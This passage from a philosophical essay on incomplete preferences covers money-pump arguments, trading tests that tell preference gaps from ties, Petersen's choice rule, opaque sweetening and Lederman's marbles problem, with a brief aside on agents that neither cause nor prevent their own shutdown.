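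The complete class theorem does concern strategies that are worse than an available alternative, but it assumes an agent whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Dutch book arguments show that someone with inconsistent degrees of belief can accept bets that together guarantee a loss, but they restrict beliefs rather than preferences. Thornley is right about what these results assume. Money pumps could supply the missing argument for completeness, but unlike a theorem's proof, they rest on premises that an opponent can reject.

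Completeness also plays a part in the money-pump argument for transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A and strictly prefers neither to B. If it is indifferent between B and each seaside week, its ties are not transitive, and Gustafsson can turn them into a cycle with small charges:

- Charge $1 for A+, and suppose the agent still prefers it to A.
- B was tied with A+, so the agent now prefers B to A+ with the charge.
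- Charge a cent for B. If the cent is small enough, the agent still prefers B to A+ with its $1 charge.
- A was tied with B, so the agent now prefers A to B with its charge.

The agent therefore prefers A+ with its charge to A, A to B with its charge, and B with its charge to A+ with its charge. These preferences form a cycle, which the pump with the payment at the start exploits.

If the agent has gaps in its preferences instead, the charges may not create any new preferences, in which case no cycle appears. Its preferences were also transitive to begin with. The pump works only if the agent is indifferent whenever it has no strict preference, which completeness guarantees. This is why Gustafsson holds that the argument for transitivity works if the hard cases are merely vague but fails if the options may be unranked.

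The book defends completeness first and then relies on it for transitivity, continuity and the strongest versions of independence. If the argument for completeness fails, much of the rest is therefore undermined. The money-pump argument against cycles would still hold, as would a slightly broader result that Gustafsson argues for without assuming completeness: if an agent weakly prefers each option in a chain to the next, it can't rationally prefer the last to the first. Getting from this result to transitivity requires completeness, which rules out a preferential gap between the first and last options.

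Mandler thinks that rational preferences must be transitive but need not be complete, and in his *Introduction* he promises a defence of transitivity that doesn't assume completeness. Such a defence might start with an agent that prefers A++ to A+ and A+ to A but has no ranking between A++ and A. The agent holds A, and someone offers it A++ and then A+. Under Mandler's rule it refuses A++, which it can't rank against A, and accepts A+. It ends up with A+ when it could have had A++, which it prefers. Thornley's rule would prevent this loss, but only by making the agent turn down A+, which it prefers to A. Both rules therefore need transitive strict preferences to work as intended.

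### Trading as a test

The same trades can help an experimenter tell a gap from a tie. Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, argues that exchanging unranked options can leave an agent worse off, while exchanging tied options cannot. A single choice can't distinguish a gap from a tie, so the small-improvement test compares several choices, and a trading test links them in a sequence.

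Mandler (2025), in *The Myth of the Indifference Curve*, defines a tie much as Eliaz and Ok do, by whether two options compare the same way with every other option. He proves that two options are tied exactly when exchanging one for the other can never turn a harmless series of trades into a harmful one. For the agent with a gap, exchanging A+ for B is harmless, but then exchanging B for A leaves it with A, which it likes less than A+. So A and B are not tied. If they were, the agent would prefer A+ to B, and exchanging A+ for B would already be a loss.

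An experimenter could use four tasks and explain all the offers in each one beforehand. The agent must first show that it reliably chooses A+ over A.

1. It holds A+ and receives one offer, to exchange it for B.
2. It holds B and receives one offer, to exchange it for A+.
3. It holds A+ and can exchange it for B. If it does, it can then exchange B for A.
4. It holds A+ and faces the pump with the payment at the start: pay $1 to keep A+, or else exchange it for A, or else for B.

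The table shows the results we should expect if agents with preference gaps toss a coin whenever their preferences and rules don't determine a choice.

| Agent | Takes B for A+ | Takes A+ for B | Ends task 3 with A | Pays in task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie between A and B | Never | Always | Never | Never |
| Gap, no rule | Half the time | Half the time | A quarter of the time | Never |
| Gap, Thornley's rule | Half the time | Half the time | Never | Never |
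| Gap, Mandler's rule | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| Cycle, looks ahead | Always | Never | Never | Always |
| Cycle, doesn't look ahead | Always | Never | Always | Never |

The two cyclic agents lose in different tasks. The one that looks ahead keeps A+ in task 3 because it foresees that the exchanges would leave it with A, but the same foresight makes it pay in task 4. The one that doesn't look ahead refuses in task 4 to pay for what it already has, but it accepts both exchanges in task 3 and ends up with A.

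An agent with a gap and no rule is easy to identify. In 20 rounds of task 3, it should end up with A about five times, and the chance that it never does is 0.3%. If an agent with a tie answers the first offer wrongly 5% of the time, it would take B about once in 20 rounds. It would then accept A half the time, so it should end up with A about once in 40 rounds.

An agent that follows Gustafsson's rule of caution gives the same results in the table as one that follows Thornley's rule, but the two behave differently during task 3. The cautious agent never gives up A+ in that task, although it trades A+ for B half the time when no further offer will follow. The longer pump would confirm the difference, since the cautious agent would trade A++ for A+ and the agent that follows Thornley's rule would not.

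An agent following Mandler's rule refuses to exchange A+ for B or B for A+. Laziness could also lead an agent to refuse both exchanges, but a lazy agent for which A and B were tied would exchange B for A+ if the boat trip was worth the trouble. The experimenter can check whether it is by letting the agent exchange A for A+. If the agent always does so but still refuses to exchange B for A+, laziness is not enough to explain the refusal, though preferences that change with what the agent owns could still explain it.

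Changing rankings complicate these tasks too. If the agent draws a new ranking at each offer, sometimes putting every seaside week first and sometimes every mountain week, and doesn't plan for these changes, it will behave like an agent with a gap and no rule. If it instead keeps one ranking throughout each task, it will behave like an agent that follows Thornley's rule.

A longer series can distinguish some of these cases. The experimenter gives the agent A, offers to exchange it for B and back several times, and then offers A+, B and A in turn. An agent with one ranking for the whole series won't go back and forth between A and B. An agent that draws a new ranking for each choice will, but if it then gives up A+ for B, it will still accept A half the time. An agent that has a gap and follows Thornley's rule will go back and forth early on but will always refuse A after giving up A+. An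 agent with changing rankings could produce this pattern only by refusing A even when its current ranking puts A above B. The experimenter must run the series in one session, or in one conversation with a language model, because the agent can't follow Thornley's rule without a record of what it has turned down.

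## Whether agents with gaps would fill them, and how they should choose under uncertainty

An agent with gaps can avoid trading its way to a loss if it follows a rule like Thornley's or Mandler's. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who write about AI safety, argue that it would still gain by filling the gaps before trading starts, and that such agents therefore tend to end up with complete preferences.

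### Filling gaps by contract

Wentworth and Lorell treat an agent with gaps as a committee of "subagents". Each subagent has a complete ranking and can veto any exchange, so the committee prefers one option to another only when every subagent does.

In their example, John and David must share a pizza. Both like cheese least and sausage most. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom above anchovy, while David ranks anchovy above pepperoni above mushroom. As a committee, they therefore prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no ranking between anchovy and either of them, which is the pattern of A+, A and B.

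John and David start with a cheese pizza and receive three offers to exchange their current pizza for another. Suppose each offer is equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy or sausage, so that there are 64 equally likely series of offers. Before the offers begin, they can sign a contract in which John promises not to veto exchanges of mushroom for anchovy and David promises not to veto exchanges of anchovy for pepperoni.

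| Number of series that end with | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 4 | 14 | 9 | 37 |
| Only John's promise | 1 | 13 | 13 | 37 |
| Both promises | 1 | 19 | 7 | 37 |
| John's promise, and David's with probability 2/3 | 1 | 17 | 9 | 37 |

If both promises always held, anchovy would become less likely, and David might lose by signing. Wentworth and Lorell therefore randomize whether a promise takes effect, using probabilities that leave the chance of anchovy unchanged. Here David's promise should hold two thirds of the time. The contract then moves 3 series in 64 from mushroom to pepperoni and changes nothing else, so both should sign.

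The contract also removes the gap. If both promises hold, the committee ranks sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. If only John's promise holds, the committee still has no preference between pepperoni and anchovy, but it now ranks both the same way against every other topping, so one utility function can give them equal scores.

John and David must agree on how likely each offer is, or there may be no probabilities that both would accept. They must also ignore future offers when they vote on an exchange but consider them when they sign. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this is odd, but it would make sense if a designer or a training process had set the preferences in advance.

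The argument works well for two people who each have a complete ranking. It is less clear that it applies to a single agent with gaps, because the contract never gets the committee a pizza it prefers to the one it would have had from the same offers without the contract. In some series of offers, the contract replaces mushroom with anchovy, and in others it replaces anchovy with pepperoni or the reverse, but the committee ranks neither pair. The gain appears only when we compare the overall chances of getting each pizza, and philosophers disagree about whether an agent with gaps has to compare gambles that way.

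### A rule for choosing between plans

Sami Petersen replies in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that the committee misses out because it refuses every exchange it can't rank, which an agent with gaps doesn't have to do. His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, compares whole plans, which specify what the agent will do in every situation it might reach. The agent may follow any plan that is acceptable among those still available, unless it earlier ranked another such plan higher.

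Petersen adapts his test of which options are acceptable from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The agent crosses out every option that it ranks below another, then every option tied with one it has crossed out, and so on. Suppose it prefers A+ to A and is indifferent between A and B, but has no ranking between A+ and B. Crossing out only A would leave both A+ and B. Bradley's rule also removes B, because B is tied with A. This extra step matters only when preferences aren't transitive. Petersen doesn't need transitivity, only the weaker condition that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one.

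In the pizza example, an agent that plans this way would accept some unranked exchanges. It could always exchange mushroom for anchovy, and exchange anchovy for pepperoni unless anchovy was the first offer and pepperoni the third. This plan gives the same chances as the contract, without a random draw. By Petersen's standard, it beats refusing every unranked exchange because its expected utility is higher on every utility function that fits the agent's preferences.

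Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and its choice rule never permits one. He proves that his rule makes an agent invulnerable if it plans afresh at every step or reasons backwards from the last choice. For an agent that makes one plan and sticks to it, the result is true by construction. The theorems allow for chance events but assume that preferences don't change. For agents that plan afresh, they also assume that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

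These results show that gaps don't have to lead to losses, but they don't answer Gustafsson's objection that rationality can't require an agent to look back at options it has lost.

### Do past choices fill the gaps?

Petersen also addresses the worry that such a rule will gradually hide an agent's gaps. He calls this effect trammelling and defines it as the shrinking of the set of permissible options through repeated choice.

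For choices that the agent foresees, his argument is conceptual. He imagines a mule that can't rank hay against water and sets off towards the hay. We can now predict where it will end up, but it was free to choose either one, and walking towards the hay hasn't given it a preference. Similarly, an agent that carries out one of several permissible plans hasn't filled a gap in its preferences.

Unforeseen offers are different, because an agent that has given up A+ for B must refuse a surprise offer of A. Petersen proves that this effect is limited when there are no chance events. If the options fall into groups so that the agent ranks every pair within a group and no pair across groups, the best option in each group remains permissible whenever it is available, however many surprises came before. For example, if one group is seaside weeks and the other is mountain weeks, the agent stays free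 to choose between the best of each.

But most gaps don't allow this sorting. For the agent that counts rest double on one utility function and adventure double on the other, B is unranked against A but below A++, the seaside week with two extras. A and A++ belong in the same group, and so do A++ and B, but A and B don't. The limit to gaps that allow the sorting suits Thornley's proposal, in which no improvement closes the gap between a long and a short course of events, but it leaves out gaps that a large enough sweetening would close.

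### Preferences in the rule and preferences in behaviour

In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects that the preferences the agent's behaviour reveals may differ from those Petersen's rule starts with. For shutdown, only the behaviour matters. A shutdownable agent must not spend resources to cause or prevent its shutdown, but must still spend them to get better outcomes whether or not it is shut down. This requires a gap in its behaviour, which a gap in the rule's starting preferences may not produce.

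Petersen answers that we need the underlying preferences to predict what the agent will do next. He gives the example of an agent that first chooses between A and B+, then between A+ and B, and keeps both. Suppose these are holidays in successive years, the agent knows about both choices in advance, and the order doesn't matter to it. His rule permits three plans:

- A and then A+
- B+ and then A+
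- B+ and then B

The rule forbids choosing A and then B, because the agent could have had both improved holidays instead. An observer who saw the agent choose A+ and B+ might conclude that seaside and mountains were tied, and so wrongly predict that the agent would never choose B over A+.

But the example also supports Wentworth. Each permitted plan fits a complete ranking: seaside first, a tie between A and B, or mountains first. The forbidden plan is the only one that fits no complete and transitive ranking, since taking A over B+ and B over A+ would put A above itself. So the rule forbids the only pair of choices that would have revealed the gap. If the observer restarts the agent many times, all three plans may appear, but an agent that drew a new ranking for each run could produce the same results.

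Later offers can also make an agent appear to have a preference. Another commenter describes an agent that can keep A or exchange it for B, knowing that it can then exchange B for A+. Petersen's rule makes it give up A every time, because finishing with A would be worse than finishing with A+. Someone who recorded only the first exchange would conclude that the agent preferred B to A. To find out whether it does, the experimenter has to offer that exchange alone and make clear that no further offers will follow.

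Researchers face a harder problem when they can't choose the menus people choose from. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro, 2025) considers this case. Testing whether the choices fit some preference becomes computationally hard once that preference may be incomplete.

### Two boxes and a hidden coin

Whether an agent with gaps should sign Wentworth and Lorell's contract depends on how it compares gambles. The philosopher Caspar Hare isolated the problem in 2010 with a case called opaque sweetening. Someone tosses a fair coin out of sight to decide which of two boxes holds a voucher for A and which holds one for B, then adds a small extra, usually a dollar, to one box.

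| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain box | A | B |
| Sweetened box | B+ | A+ |

The agent prefers A+ to A and B+ to B but has no ranking between any seaside week and any mountain week. Under the principle of stochastic dominance, an agent should prefer one gamble to another if the first offers at least as high a chance of reaching every level of prize and a higher chance of reaching some level. The sweetened box meets this condition. Both boxes give a one-half chance of something at least as good as A and a one-half chance of something at least as good as B, but only the sweetened box gives any chance of something at least as good as A+ or B+.

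Considering each outcome of the coin toss separately gives a different result. If the coin landed heads, the boxes hold A and B+, and if it landed tails, they hold B and A+. The agent doesn't rank the items in either pair. So it knows that it wouldn't prefer the contents of the sweetened box if it could see them, and it might conclude that it may take either box.

The conflict arises only if the agent has a gap between A and B. If A and B were tied, the agent would prefer B+ to A and A+ to B, so it would prefer the sweetened box whichever way the coin landed.

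This suggests a way to distinguish some agents with gaps from agents that alternate between complete rankings. The sweetened box offers an agent better chances whether it currently ranks the seaside or the mountains first, so an agent that alternates between these rankings should always take that box. If an agent reliably takes A+ over A and B+ over B but often takes the plain box, changing rankings can't explain its choices unless it has misunderstood the gamble. We would learn less if an agent always took the sweetened box, since an agent with gaps that compares chances would do the same.

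### Chances or states?

Hare gave arguments for both answers. In one of his arguments for the sweetened box, which Lederman (2023) explains in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, he imagines a third box that holds A+ on heads and B+ on tails. This box is better than the plain one whichever way the coin lands. It differs from the sweetened box only in which side of the coin goes with which prize, and that shouldn't matter. So the sweetened box must be better than the plain one too. Hare also worked out a theory that permits taking the plain box, but he rejected it.

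Bales, Cohen and Handfield defend the permission to take either box. They hold that an agent may choose an option if it is certain that the alternative would not give it anything it prefers. Miriam Schoenfield defended a similar principle in 2014, arguing that anyone who demands more cares about something beyond the value of what the agent will get. Gaps cause an agent fewer problems under this view, because it has fewer requirements to meet. The view would also allow a single agent with gaps to decline the pizza contract.

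Ryan Doody argued in 2019 that, for agents with incomplete preferences, comparing gambles state by state conflicts with transitivity. Hare's third box shows how the conflict arises. If the agent prefers that box to the plain one, and is indifferent between it and the sweetened box, transitivity requires it to prefer the sweetened box to the plain one. An agent that lacks this preference must violate transitivity or care which side of a fair coin brings which prize. Agents that compare gambles by the chances of each prize avoid this conflict.

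Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend comparing chances. They first examine deference, the idea that an agent may adopt the attitudes it would have if fully informed. Suppose one bet gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. A fully informed agent would not be indifferent between them, but an agent should be indifferent before the coin lands. Anyone who relies on deference must therefore explain why an agent may adopt its informed self's lack of a preference but not its lack of indifference.

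Another argument for taking either box is that only final outcomes matter, so an agent should ignore any state in which it doesn't rank the two outcomes. Francis and Gustafsson show that if this also means preferring whichever gamble wins in the remaining states, it leads to a cycle. Suppose three states are equally likely:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A+ | B | A |
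| G2 | A | A+ | B |
| G3 | B | A | A+ |

G1 is better than G2 in state 1, and the agent doesn't rank their prizes in the other two states. Likewise, G2 is better than G3 in state 2, and G3 is better than G1 in state 3. Ignoring the unranked states would therefore create a cycle of preferences, even though all three gambles give the same chances of the same prizes. This makes it harder to base Bales and colleagues' principle on the idea that unranked states don't count, but it doesn't refute the principle, which permits a choice without requiring a preference.

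Francis and Gustafsson think that caring about final outcomes means caring about what is good in them. In their example, the prizes are careers as a lawyer or a poet, and the sweetening is an extra dollar of salary. The sweetened gamble gives the same chance of a fulfilling career and slightly more money on average, so there is a reason to prefer it and no overall reason against it.

Their positive argument is meant to show that the agent shouldn't care which side of the coin brings A and which brings B. It uses a third prize, H, that is worse than both A and B in every respect, such as spending the week at home.

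| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | A | B | H |
| K2 | H | B | A |
| K3 | B | H | A |
| K4 | B | A | H |

K1 and K2 both give B in state 2 and differ only in the order of A and H. The agent ranks A above H, so there is no gap between them, and Francis and Gustafsson assume that it is then indifferent to their order. For the same reason, it is indifferent between K2 and K3, which differ only in the order of B and H, and between K3 and K4, which differ only in the order of A and H. By transitivity, it is indifferent between K1 and K4. Both give H in state 3, so if we set that state aside, the agent must be indifferent between A-then-B and B-then-A.

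Defenders of the plain box can reject the step that sets aside states with the same prize, which relies on an axiom called the sure-thing principle. But they would have to abandon that standard principle as well as the comparison of chances, which seems a lot to give up for permission to ignore the extra. If Francis and Gustafsson are right, opaque sweetening only restricts what an agent with gaps may do and doesn't count against the gaps themselves. But they also say it is far from clear that incomplete preferences are rational.

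### When no prize is better but the gamble is

Harvey Lederman accepts that an agent should take the sweetened box, but *Of marbles and matchsticks* describes a remaining problem. Mira collects marbles and matchsticks. She values each additional marble as much as the last, and likewise for matchsticks, at least in small numbers. She neither likes nor dislikes risk. Someone offers her a coin toss. On heads she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and on tails she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. She does not rank either result against what she has now.

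On average, the toss gains her one marble and one matchstick, which she would gladly accept as a gift. But she doesn't prefer either prize to keeping what she has. Under Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance, an agent that prefers one gamble to another must prefer some prize of the first to some prize of the second, so Mira should not prefer the toss. The principle allows taking the sweetened box, because A+ is better than A even though they come up on different sides of the coin.

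Negative Dominance conflicts with independence, the axiom that mixing each of two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better. Write (4, −2) for gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles. Lederman's argument goes as follows:

1. Mira is indifferent between what she has and an even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0), and likewise for (0, 4) or (0, −4).
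2. By independence, she is also indifferent between what she has and a roll of a four-sided die that gives each of these four prizes.
3. Replacing (−4, 0) with (−4, 4), and (0, −4) with (4, −4), improves the die roll, so she prefers the improved roll to what she has.
4. An even chance of (−4, 4) or (0, 4) is worth (−2, 4) to her, and an even chance of (4, 0) or (4, −4) is worth (4, −2). By independence, the improved roll is therefore worth the same as the coin toss.

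So Mira must prefer the coin toss to what she has. Lederman (2023) shows in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* that the conflict remains even if she can rank trades with more lopsided terms.

An agent with complete preferences can satisfy both principles, so this result does show a disadvantage of incompleteness. Representing Mira's preferences by a set of utility functions keeps independence but gives up Negative Dominance. Francis and Gustafsson accept this, and describe someone who would choose a job with $160,000 and 35 days of holiday over an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble is worse on average for both pay and holiday, so preferring the certain job seems reasonable even if she doesn't rank it against either of the jobs the gamble could give her.

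Lederman wants an explanation of why Mira should care about an average she will never receive. He finds a preference for the toss easier to accept if her options are always ranked but the ranking is vague, because the toss could then be definitely better even though neither prize is definitely better.

Lederman also constructs a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and stochastic dominance but drops independence. On this theory, a gamble is worth its average only when Mira ranks all its prizes against one another. An even chance of gaining four of each or losing two of each is then worth the same as gaining one of each, but she needn't prefer the original toss to what she has. He has doubts about this theory too, and discusses whether the problem shows that rational preferences must be complete.

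Dropping independence could also have a practical drawback. Suppose Mira could play the original game 100 times and her valuations stayed the same throughout. She would have about a 99.9% chance of finishing with more marbles and more matchsticks, and would gain 100 of each on average. If she considers each game separately, she may refuse every one. To secure the gain, she would have to decide on the whole series in advance, much as John and David did with their contract.
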